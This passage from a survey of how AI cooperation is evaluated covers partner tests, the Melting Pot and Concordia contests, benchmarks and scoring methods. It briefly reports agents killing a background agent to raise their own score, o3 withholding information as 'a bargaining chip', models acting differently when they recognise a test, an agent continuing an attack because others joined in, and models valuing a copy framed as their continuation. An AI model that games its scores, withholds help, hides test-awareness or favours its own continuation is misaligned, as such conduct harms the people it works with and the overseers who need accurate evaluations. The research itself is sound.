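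In cross-play, every partner still learned by the same algorithm. A test with held-out partners removes this restriction. The evaluator builds or collects partners by other means, such as different algorithms or hand-written rules, and keeps them away from the agent and its designers until the test. The partner swap in the Prediction Game was a small test of this kind. The score in such a test depends on which partners the evaluator chose.

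### Partners from a different implementation

If two companies each implemented the same published algorithm, their programs would differ in more than the random seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues asked whether such differences matter in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026). They studied Other-Play, which discourages agents from making arbitrary choices between equivalent options, such as left and right in the corridor. They tested it in Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi.

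The researchers wrote 22 versions of the training program and ran each with eight seeds, producing 176 trained teams. The versions differed in details that a published description might not specify, including the type and depth of the neural network, the learning-rate schedule and the discount factor. These details strongly affected self-play scores. Networks without memory did much worse than those with it, and half of the versions scored below the researchers' minimum of 5 in self-play.

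With those 11 versions excluded, teams of agents from different seeds of one version scored 4.89 on average, and teams from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within chance. For Other-Play in this game, cross-play between seeds was therefore a good substitute for the more demanding test across versions.

The result covers one game, one cooperation algorithm and versions from one research group. Engineers who had never spoken to one another might also interpret the algorithm's description differently. Other-Play is designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, and algorithms without this feature may be more sensitive to differences between versions. Wolski and colleagues cite earlier work in which two of the settings they varied noticeably changed the cross-play scores of plain IPPO agents. Even a thorough test of this kind would only cover cases where all parties have agreed on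 the algorithm.

The number of seeds matters too. One version produced three noticeably weak teams out of eight, so a test with two or three seeds could easily have been misleading. Training took up to nine hours per team, so larger samples would be slow to produce.

### Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a set of simulated social situations for testing reinforcement-learning agents with unfamiliar agents. Each test scenario combines a substrate, which is the physical world with its map and rules, and a background population of agents that the tested agents have never encountered (*Melting Pot 2.0*, 2022). The tested agents may train on the substrate beforehand, so only the other agents are new to them.

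Scenarios come in two modes. In resident mode, a few strangers join a majority of tested agents, which tests whether the agents' cooperation survives newcomers who may exploit it. In visitor mode, a few tested agents join a majority of strangers and have to fit in. Designers don't know in advance how many copies of their agent will take part, which penalises agents that specialise rigidly. In Clean Up, for example, a group in which two agents always clean and the rest always eat can do well, but a lone eater among strangers who also only eat will soon run out of apples.

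*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition on four substrates, including Clean Up and a prisoner's dilemma arena, each with 7 to 16 players. The organisers used special rewards to train background agents with particular habits, such as cleaning the river only while others were cleaning. In the final phase, agents from 23 teams faced 51 scenarios that the teams had not been able to inspect. Eight teams beat the organisers' best baseline.

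The winning team hand-coded its agents instead of training them. It wrote separate rules for each of the four substrates, with a search algorithm for finding routes and a way to tell its own agents from strangers. It could do this because the substrates were known in advance and worked in fairly simple ways. The top two teams did very well on a few substrates and badly on others, but the ranking averaged scores over all four.

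The score also counted only the tested agents' rewards. In one recorded episode, two tested agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. If the territory is worth 30 points, three agents sharing it equally get 10 each. Removing the background agent raises the score per tested agent to 15, although the total is still 30. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off, especially when the teams used hand-written rules.

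A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), supports the suspicion that the ranking rewarded something other than cooperation. The researchers labelled scenarios by the cooperative abilities they seemed to require, and estimated each entry's abilities from the scenarios in which it did well. Top entries were more likely to score highly where no such ability was needed, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. These estimates depend on the labels, which the researchers want to refine. But the contest does show that including unfamiliar partners does not ensure that a test measures cooperation if an agent can score well by getting rid of them.

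### The Concordia contest

The same organisers' next contest, in 2024, used language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five settings: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to strike, forming an alliance between two villages, and playing a series of games on a reality show. Players say in ordinary language what they want to do, and a program called the game master, which also uses a language model, determines what happens.

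Contestants submitted the software around the model, such as its memory and the questions used to prompt it before it acts. Every entry ran on the same small model from 2024, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could gain an advantage by paying for a stronger one. The final scenarios changed the time, place and number of players, and used background players whom contestants had not seen.

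Entries averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five of the 25 teams did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several contestants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had overfitted their agents to them. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that the organisers had labelled in advance as requiring persuasion, negotiation or coordination.

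The organisers then let five of the top entries and the baseline play with one another. They ranked agents by Elo rating, which rises when an agent outscores others:

| Agent | Place with background players | Elo | Place among finalists | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1588 | 6 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 |
| Super agent | 3 | 1566 | 4 | 1476 |
| Cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1 | 1561 |
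| Loss aversion agent | 5 | 1562 | 3 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 1477 | 5 | 1459 |

The leading algorithm fell to last place, behind the baseline, when its partners changed. The winner, Cgcal, was designed to identify what the other players had in common while still taking its own profit into account.

Part of this reversal may be due to chance. Megamind's first-round lead of 24 points over Cgcal corresponds to an expected win rate of only about 53%. Among the finalists, Cgcal led Megamind by 128 points, which corresponds to about 68%. Smith and colleagues also ranked the finalists by three voting rules, all of which put the same agents in the top three places but placed Megamind fourth instead of last. An evaluator who had stopped after the first round would still have picked an agent that did poorly with other strong entries.

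### New kitchens

Melting Pot tests agents with new partners in a familiar physical environment, while *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* changes both the partners and the environment. In each kitchen, two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it for 20 points. Agents train in computer-generated kitchens and are then tested in unseen ones, including the five standard layouts that most Overcooked studies use for both training and testing.

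The researchers trained MAPPO agents for about 400 million steps with four ways of generating kitchens. The simplest places walls, pots and counters at random. Two others select or edit kitchens that seem useful for learning, and a method called PAIRED trains a second program to design them. These are the average scores on the five standard layouts, for the best network the researchers tried:

| Training kitchens | Average score |
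|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 |
| Selected for usefulness | 0.7 |
| Edited | 0.6 |
| Designed by a trained program (PAIRED) | 13.1 |
| The five test kitchens themselves | 216.8 |

Agents that had practised in the five test kitchens delivered almost 11 soups per episode. The best agents that had not practised in them delivered fewer than one, and delivered at least two in only 14.6% of episodes. The same network can learn all five kitchens, so the low scores come from the change of layout. Agents trained in just one of the five also did badly in the other four. About a quarter of the random training kitchens made it impossible to deliver any soup, which contributed to the problem.

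The ranking of the training methods also changed. PAIRED did best in the kitchens, whereas in earlier navigation tasks such as mazes, selecting useful levels had worked better than the other methods, including PAIRED.

For the partner tests, the researchers trained 24 partners of low, medium and high skill for each standard kitchen. With these partners, the PAIRED agent did better than an agent that moved at random, but often only slightly. This result is weak evidence of how well it works with unfamiliar partners, because in most of these kitchens it could hardly cook even with its own training partner. The results for agents that had practised in the test kitchens are a better measure, because only the partners were new to them. Those agents did better than the PAIRED agent, but they had the advantage of already knowing the kitchens.

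### Do the usual rankings hold on other tasks?

Researchers have often judged cooperative algorithms by their results in StarCraft battles and simulated football. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran 11 well-known algorithms on tasks without opponents. They chose tasks that they consider closer to uses such as warehouse work and search and rescue. These are some of the average returns over five seeds:

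| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | HAPPO | CDS | EMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest warehouse, four robots, hard mode | 6.9 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| Larger warehouse, four robots, hard mode | 1.4 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Foraging, five agents and three items | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Overcooked, cramped room | 287 | 280 | 0 | 0 | 187 | 0 |
| Cooperative Pong | −0.3 | 13 | 200 | 26 | 197 | 197 |

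The algorithms did not rank as they usually do. EMC, MASER and EOI, which add rewards for exploring and had achieved top results in StarCraft or football, did worse than standard algorithms on most of these tasks. CDS, which also adds such rewards, was among the best in the warehouse but scored zero in the foraging task above. MAPPO was the best algorithm in the warehouse in the 2020 benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, but here HAPPO, CDS and a third newer method outperformed it. QMIX failed completely in the warehouse but came close to the top score in Pong.

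Some of these reversals may come from the hyperparameters. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly kept the values that each algorithm's designers had recommended for their own hard tasks, and did no extensive tuning for the new ones. A practitioner might also use a downloaded algorithm without much tuning, but the scores don't show how well each algorithm could do with more. Results also varied widely between seeds. The highest average in the smallest warehouse was 27.9, with a reported spread of plus or minus 19.7.

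Some tasks also resemble real uses less closely than others. The warehouse is a simplified version of an actual job, while the task that represents search and rescue is a maze video game in which two players help each other through walls. No algorithm found an effective policy for the maze game. Training on the warehouse tasks took nine hours on average for MAA2C and 19 days for EMC.

### From simulation to a motorway

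On busy roads, small variations in human driving can grow into waves of stop-and-go traffic. A car that keeps a steadier speed can weaken a wave for everyone behind it. In late 2022, four universities working with Nissan and Tennessee's transport department tested this with 100 specially equipped cars, according to Vanderbilt University's *Real World Research* (2023). The cars drove for five days on Interstate 24 near Nashville, among ordinary drivers who had not trained with them.

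| Setting | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Ring-shaped test track, one automated car | 43% less fuel and 98% fewer heavy braking events |
| Simulation | Average energy savings of more than 15% |
| Interstate 24, one controlled car in one of four lanes | Smaller swings in speed, and smaller speed differences between vehicles |

The track figures come from *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) and cover all the vehicles on the ring. The prediction comes from a researcher on the motorway project, whom INFORMS (2023) quotes on the machine-learning algorithms they designed for it. The motorway result comes from *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, which used a roadside system that tracks every vehicle. Vanderbilt University reported that, in the project's preliminary results, one equipped car could influence up to 20 cars around it.

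The effect measured on the motorway is in the predicted direction, but it doesn't confirm the predicted size, because the simulation result is for energy use and the motorway result is for speed. Smoother driving usually saves fuel, but smaller swings in speed around one car could mean savings well above or below 15%. The simulated savings also came from a controller developed with machine learning, whereas the motorway result came from one using an explicit feedback rule. The effect of a single car also doesn't show whether the 100 cars worked well together.

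The 43% from the track is an even less reliable guide to motorway traffic. On a single-lane ring, the same drivers follow one another throughout, whereas motorway drivers can overtake the steady car, move into the gap in front of it or leave at the next exit.

One way to narrow the gap between simulation and the real world is to make the simulation less predictable. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes an experiment that trained driving policies in simulation and then ran them, without further training, on a small-scale physical roundabout. Adding random noise to the policies' observations and actions during training cut travel times by 5% compared with training without noise. In a follow-up, training against deliberately chosen disturbances worked better than training with random noise.

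## The case for simple tests

The argument against adding noise, strangers or large groups to a simple test has four premises: realistic environments test general skill along with cooperation, obscure the causes of a result, cost too much to run often, and still differ from deployment.

### Four premises and their replies

In a complex environment, a low score may reflect a lack of other skills rather than a failure to cooperate. An agent in a simulated company, for example, may have to read long documents and use several programs before it has any chance to cooperate. Smith and colleagues designed the scenarios in the Concordia contest so that an agent could reach its own goal only by finding gains it could share with others. Selfishness brings no advantage there, but an agent can still fail by negotiating badly. Experimenters can address this problem by measuring skill separately, as Wang,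 Yang and colleagues did when they compared teams with divided information to teams with full information. Simple games also require some skill. In the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues used, players have to add up the contributions themselves, so a wasted contribution may be due to an arithmetic error.

It is also hard to tell what caused a result when many things happen at once. Atif, Atif and colleagues could trace a reversed ranking to a tie-breaking rule because their predators' learned values were all in tables. But simplicity alone doesn't reveal causes. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) had models choose how many credits they and another model would earn. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 each valued credits for a copy described as its own continuation as highly as its own credits. When the models were then told that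 future partners would see their decisions, Sol became more generous towards other models, while Fable, which had been generous to almost everyone from the start, hardly changed.

Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol cooperates with less similar models mainly because it may gain from doing so, and that Fable mostly has other reasons. Their conclusion assumes that publicity changes only what a model can expect in return, not how much it cares about its partner. They could not have separated these motives using the standard version alone. A simple test makes such comparisons easy because adding a condition may take only one more sentence in the prompt.

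The time each run takes matters because results vary from run to run. If five of ten runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be between 19% and 81%. With 500 successes in 1,000 runs, the range narrows to 47–53%. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 50% and 60%, an experimenter needs nearly 400 runs of each method, which is impractical if one run takes days. However, more runs reduce only the error due to chance. A million noiseless matches would measure tit-for-tat's score very precisely, but that score would still be wrong for players who misread one another.

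The last premise is that even an elaborate simulation leaves out important features of deployment. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulation with 10,000 agents that still had cooperative goals and rules fixed by the designer, so despite its size it did not test conflicting interests. But some gaps matter more than others. To find out whether robots will block one another, a warehouse operator needs a simulation with the right aisles and the right number of robots, but not realistic lighting. People also commonly complain that tests are not realistic enough. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of deployed agents, criticises existing safety evaluations as often too constrained and difficult to map to real deployments.

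### What simple games make possible

Willis and colleagues defend simple games because they separate strategic reasoning from the difficulty of operating in a complex environment, and because researchers can analyse them exhaustively. Because a player sees only how many others cooperated, three opponents can produce just four different observations per round. The number of different histories a strategy can face in a seven-round game is therefore

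$$\sum_{r=0}^{6} 4^r = 5{,}461 .$$

The researchers ran every strategy 30 times on each of these histories because some strategies involve chance. If players could see who had done what, there would be about 300,000 histories. Adding a third action as well would raise the number to about 400 million.

Having models write whole strategies in advance makes it practical to test large groups. It also lets developers read a strategy and reject it before anyone uses it.

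Exhaustive analysis is not feasible for large groups. In a group of 64, a seven-round game has about 70 billion possible histories. Willis and colleagues therefore analysed strategies exhaustively only in groups of four, but the worst collapse in their simulated populations came in groups of 64. They also accept that assuming two actions, fixed strategies and anonymity limits how far their results generalise. Anonymity is a reasonable assumption for their example of assistants that share an online service, but a poor one for agents in one office, who can learn which colleagues are reliable.

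### Measuring the properties of agents

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli argues that neither simple dilemmas nor whole simulated scenarios give robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave. She says that simple games are hard to generalise from and complex ones are hard to interpret, and she also gives reasons specific to language models.

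Language models respond strongly to wording. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one model went from 2% to 100% cooperation when the researchers presented the prisoner's dilemma as a neutral task with identical payoffs. The model had apparently been reacting to a game it recognised, which Tilli fears will happen with famous games.

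Researchers can tell that a model is following a script if it plays a famous game the same way after the payoffs change. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) first gives the game a new story and new action names. It then changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is no longer the best one, for example by making cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

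Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025 that the conventions that emerge among language models can't be told apart from the effects of leaked training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the team whose experiment they criticised, accepts that such contamination is an important problem but denies that it explains the main findings.

Tilli also argues that current language models pursue goals too weakly for their cooperation to mean much. A model that cooperates only because it pursues goals weakly may stop once it becomes more capable. Recent results weaken this objection somewhat. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The newest Google models cooperated throughout repeated games but always defected when nobody could punish them, which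 suggests that they understood their incentives. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, when a purely selfish player would defect. Across all models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their depth of strategic reasoning varied far less, so differences in skill probably don't explain most of that range.

Her remaining reason is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it might be being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to take misaligned actions.

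Counting such remarks is a poor way to measure recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In the credit experiment, Perrault and Wilder looked for any mention of a test or simulation in the models' available reasoning and stated reasons. GLM 5.3 mentioned one in 19% of responses in the standard version, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the models were told in the prompt that this was an evaluation, the figures rose only to 46% and 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned one in just four of 400 responses across all versions.

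Tilli proposes to break cooperative behaviour down into separate properties of agents. This involves two kinds of work. Researchers would measure how far an agent has a given property, using many different tasks so that the wording of any one task matters less. They would also find out how that property affects what happens when agents interact. As an example of the second kind, she cites an experiment in which agents used a shared resource more sustainably after considering what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Her list has 27 properties in five groups:

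| Group | Some of the properties | A question for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Altruism, spite, impartiality, patience | Will the agent help others at a cost to itself? |
| Understanding itself and others | Predicting others, judging whom to trust | What does it assume about a stranger? |
| Communication and commitments | Credibility, deception, coercion | Does it keep a promise that has become costly? |
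| Norms | Recognising, following and enforcing norms | Will it act against an agent that breaks a rule? |
| Strategy | Pursuing goals, finding mutual gains, resisting exploitation | How easily can others take advantage of it? |

Tilli does not claim that all these properties are desirable. An agent that is good at coercion may get its way more often but make the group worse off. She also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent may be able to deceive others but rarely do so.

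The main weakness, which she concedes, is that the list of properties may be wrong. If researchers have missed or badly defined an important property, their earlier analysis may become obsolete. She therefore still supports using simulated scenarios to check whether agents with certain properties produce the outcomes researchers predicted.

The properties may also interact. For example, altruism may help a group whose members are hard to exploit but ruin one whose members are easy to exploit. There are 351 pairs among 27 properties, so testing even every pair for interactions would be a large programme.

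Groups can also behave in ways that tests of single agents don't predict. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or gain a dangerous capability that none of them has. In one recent incident, an agent justified continuing an attack by noting that others were taking part, a reason that could not have arisen in a test of one agent alone. Tilli's 2026 workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, partly addresses this problem by adding properties that appear only in relation to other agents.

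### Agents that could help at no cost

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed every selfish reason not to cooperate. Ten agents, all running the same model, each held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks to complete. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and a sender kept its own copy. Their instructions were to maximise the whole group's revenue.

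A program that always asked, answered and submitted at once completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds, which the researchers used as the optimum. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program makes all the requests, the agents only have to answer them. When a program answers all the requests instead, the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks.

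| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The original scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both low, but for opposite reasons. o3 could do the task, since it did almost perfectly when answers were automatic, but it seems to have withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it and at submitting. The notes that agents wrote before acting support this, because 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way.

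The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. It answered 95% of requests in the original version, yet its score fell by two-thirds when a program made the requests. If unwillingness to share were its only problem, automatic requests should not have lowered its score. The program asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have struggled with the number of requests.

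A small bonus for each piece sent raised o3's score from 17% to about 49% of the optimum. Spelling out the best procedure, without any bonus, raised it from 17% to about 31%. So o3 failed partly because it didn't turn a general instruction to cooperate into the right actions.

Yadav and colleagues found no significant relationship between general capability and performance in this task, but they tested only eight models, with five runs of each, and could easily have missed a real relationship. All eight models date from 2025, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current models.

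### Reaching the target whatever the risk

An agent can have a high success rate without responding to its situation. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, each player keeps 20 of 40 units if the group meets the target through equal contributions. If nobody contributes, each keeps all 40 with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is the risk of catastrophe. The group therefore does better on average by contributing nothing when $p$ is below one half, and by contributing just enough to reach the target when $p$ is above one half.

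Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games in total. In one part, six copies of the same model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from zero to certainty:

| Model | Contribution per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff (best possible: 25.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
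| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Gemini's and Grok's players always reached the target, but Grok's gave away most of what they had. Qwen's players usually contributed their share for nine rounds and then stopped, so they missed the target despite contributing almost the full amount.

Apart from Grok, the models contributed about the same at every risk level above zero. Extreme caution might explain this, because a catastrophe would leave a player with nothing, but it can't explain contributions at zero risk, which help nobody. People playing by the same rules in an earlier experiment did respond to risk, reaching the target in half of their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

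The prompt was part of the problem because it never said what a player should aim for. When the researchers added that only a player's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk, but they still contributed the same at a risk of 10% as at 90%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions to the fair share as the risk rose. Yet when asked separately which choice paid better on average, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk.

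Each model also played with five programs that followed fixed rules. The models reacted to these partners, but rarely in the most profitable way. They played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best choice happened to be the fair share. When the partners never contributed, reaching the target was impossible, but every model still contributed something. Some early contributions could be a reasonable way to learn how the partners behave, but Qwen and Grok each contributed more than 11 further units per game after the target was out of reach.

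Huynh and colleagues could identify these mistakes because the game is simple enough for them to calculate the best response exactly. In a simulated company, an evaluator would seldom know the best response.

### Human averages without human behaviour

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) compared language models with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network. Each agent chose one action to play with all its neighbours. The researchers called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

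The researchers tried nine models on a grid of 625 agents and kept Llama 4, whose average cooperation rate came closest to the human one. As with people, its cooperation fell early and then levelled off. People cooperated 37% of the time and Llama 4 agents 29%. Because the researchers chose Llama 4 for this similarity, the match is weak evidence that it behaves like people. A second network, in which some agents had many more neighbours than others, provides a more independent check, and there people cooperated 41% of the time and Llama 4 agents 31%.

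People and models differed much more in individual behaviour. On the grid, the standard deviation of cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people but 7 among the models. The models also differed from people in how their chance of cooperating depended on what their neighbours had just done. For agents that had themselves just cooperated, the difference was about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the models with agents that chose at random reduced it to about 25 points, so a lack of random variation explained only part of it.

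Such differences matter when predicting the effect of a new rule. Suppose two groups both cooperate 30% of the time. In the first, 30% of members always cooperate and the rest never do. In the second, every member cooperates in 30% of rounds. A rule that excludes anyone who cooperates less than 10% of the time would raise cooperation to 100% in the first group and change nothing in the second.

### From a simple test to a realistic one

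A simple test can disprove a general claim. The results for o3 show that telling a capable model to cooperate does not always make it do so, even when it loses nothing by helping. A simple test can also show cause and effect within that test, such as how a bonus affects o3 or how contracts affect play in the games of Tewolde and colleagues.

Simple tests are not enough to support claims about deployment. A company can't use them to learn how often its agents will withhold information, how much this will cost, or whether an agent that passed will also cooperate at work. Yadav and colleagues argue that their results probably understate the problem, since real communication takes time and real interests conflict. But a model that bargains over numbered pieces of information in an abstract game might readily share documentation with coworkers. Checking whether it does requires tests with realistic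 tasks, tools and partners.

The two kinds of test can work in sequence:

1. Find a failure in a simple test, and change one condition at a time to identify its cause.
2. Use that cause to predict what will happen in a realistic setting.
3. Run the realistic test with and without the suspected cause.
4. If the prediction fails, add features of the realistic setting to the simple test until the result changes.

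For o3, we might predict that agents in a software team will share more documentation if they get credit for answering questions. Testing this takes two versions of an expensive environment, whereas searching for the cause in that environment could take dozens. Tilli would likewise use scenarios to test a hypothesis instead of to grade agents.

The sequence can also begin with a real event. Perrault and Wilder started from incidents in which agents helped one another at the expense of their own tasks, and designed their credit experiment to distinguish between the possible motives for this. They caution that the experiment's results may not predict behaviour elsewhere, and call for evidence on when conclusions from simplified tests hold in much more realistic settings.

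## How to design and report an evaluation

Suppose a company has to choose between a standard training method and a new one for its warehouse robots. It can design the evaluation in five steps:

1. Write down the claim that the test should support. "The new method is better" is too vague. "With up to eight robots on our floor, the new method will deliver more shelves per robot per hour" names a setting, a comparison and a score.
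2. List what the robots will see, who will train and own them, how many there will be, and what will change while they work.
3. Mark where the test differs from this list.
4. Vary the assumptions that are most likely to reverse the result.
5. Report the result in every setting as well as the average.

For this company, steps 2 and 3 might produce the following table:

| | Planned warehouse | Benchmark warehouse |
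|---|---|---|
| What robots see | The whole floor through shared cameras, or nine cells each when the network fails | Nine cells each |
| Who trains and owns them | One company, which has a simulator but may later let each robot learn on the job | One experimenter with a simulator |
| How many there are | Two at night, up to eight by day | Two to four |
| What changes | The layout of the aisles, and which robots are working | Neither |

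The company can't test every difference, so step 4 requires some judgement. A difference can reverse the ranking only if it affects the two methods unequally. If a breakdown reduces both methods' deliveries by the same number, the better method stays ahead. But if the new method relies on predicting where other robots are heading, a small view would probably reduce its deliveries more than the standard method's, especially on a crowded floor. In that case, the company should vary the view and the number of robots first. A few trial runs at the extremes can test this guess. The main test should then use new runs, because settings that stood out in a small trial may have done so by chance.

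### Reference points

A score of 12 deliveries means little until we know what other agents would achieve in the same task. Five comparisons help to interpret it:

| Reference point | What it has to work with | What its gap to the tested team measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blind policies | No observations | The benefit of observing anything |
| Memoryless policies | Current observations only | The benefit of memory |
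| Independent learners | The same observations, but no central information in training | The benefit of central training |
| A single agent with all the information | Every agent's observations, and control of every action | The cost of dividing information and control |
| A fully informed central controller | The true state, and control of every action | The same cost, plus the cost of what no agent can observe |

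In the two-door task with two agents and private signals, a team that follows its signals earns 2.8, while a fully informed controller earns 10. Uncertainty about the prize that remains even when the agents pool their signals accounts for 3.04 of the 7.2 gap, and keeping the signals private accounts for another 3.96. The team loses the remaining 0.2 by following its signals instead of waiting, which even agents with no signals could do.

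In larger tasks nobody knows the best policy under private information, so an evaluator can't separate the last two parts. If the task is also too large to calculate what a central controller would score, the evaluator has to train one. The trained controller may score below the team it should outperform, because it has so many joint actions to learn about. Such a score means that training failed and isn't evidence that information is harmful.

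The blind and memoryless policies also need to be trained from scratch. Covering a trained robot's sensors shows how much that robot relies on them, but a policy trained without sensors might find another way to do the task. Comparing separately trained policies also tests whether agents need the information more directly than the information measures in the audit by Tessera and colleagues, which only detect dependence.

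For language-model teams, the usual reference point is one agent with all the data. Liu and colleagues define the relative coordination cost as the share of that agent's success rate that the team loses:

$$\text{RCC} = 1 - \frac{\text{team's success rate}}{\text{single agent's success rate}} .$$

On the easiest tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate is 15% lower with two agents than with a single agent, and 50% lower with 100 agents. In percentage points, however, the gap shrinks from 14.7 to 10, because the single agent also does badly with the amount of data used in the 100-agent tasks. Evaluators should report both success rates, so that readers can see how each one affects the ratio.

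A test of a language-model team also needs a lower reference point, an agent that has only its own share of the evidence. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) presents 65 tasks based on the hidden profile, an idea from psychology in which a group can identify the right decision only by combining what its members know. If an agent with one member's share scored high on a task, the task would not require combining information and so would not be a hidden profile.

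### Which score to use

When all agents share one reward, the total is an adequate score. In a social dilemma, the evaluator has to decide how much the division matters. Two common alternatives to the total are the reward of the worst-off agent and Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' rewards $u_1, \dots, u_n$:

$$W_{\text{Nash}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i\right)^{1/n} .$$

Here are two ways in which four agents might divide 40 points:

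| Rewards | Total | Worst-off agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 16, 16 | 40 | 4 | 8.0 |
| 3, 12, 12, 13 | 40 | 3 | 8.7 |

Both divisions have the same total, but the worst-off agent does better under the first and Nash welfare is higher under the second. Nash welfare responds to proportional changes, so tripling one poor agent's reward from 4 to 12 outweighs the other three agents' losses of at most 25% each. No calculation can settle which division is better, so the evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the results and publish each agent's reward so that others can apply a different one.

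Nash welfare has a practical advantage when agents value things on different scales. Doubling all of one agent's rewards multiplies the Nash welfare of every outcome by the same factor, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same, while the ranking by total reward may change. But Nash welfare is zero whenever one agent gets nothing, as in the most productive Clean Up group, and it isn't meaningful when rewards are negative. One remedy is to measure each agent's gain over what it would get without cooperation, provided no agent ends up below that level.

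The result also depends on whether the evaluator averages over episodes before or after calculating welfare. If two agents take turns earning 10 and 0, each averages 5 over many episodes, and the Nash welfare of those averages is 5. If the evaluator instead calculates Nash welfare for each episode and then averages, the result is 0. Averaging first suits agents that meet repeatedly, while calculating welfare first suits agents that meet only once.

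### Measuring how agents coordinate

Cardei and colleagues propose four kinds of process measure to report alongside the return. In the warehouse, they use these:

| What it describes | Warehouse measure |
|---|---|
| Interference and redundancy | Moves that fail because another robot is in the way |
| Coordinated task completion | Deliveries per time step |
| Participation and division of labour | How unevenly deliveries are spread across robots |
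| Coordination efficiency | Steps per delivery, and how often robots do nothing |

Such measures can detect changes that don't show up in the return. In the task where agents divide up jobs on a map, Cardei and colleagues retrained three algorithms with a penalty for agents that lost a contest over a job. The conflict rate fell by 22% for one algorithm, 12% for another and 4% for the third, but the return, excluding the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for all three. Whether the reduction in conflicts matters depends on effects that the reward leaves out, such as wear on the robots.

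An evaluation should report counts relative to a suitable denominator, such as the number of jobs. When Cardei and colleagues added jobs to the map, the total number of conflicts rose, but the number per job changed less and sometimes fell. An evaluation should also report interference alongside deliveries, as MAPPO's warehouse results showed.

### What papers have reported

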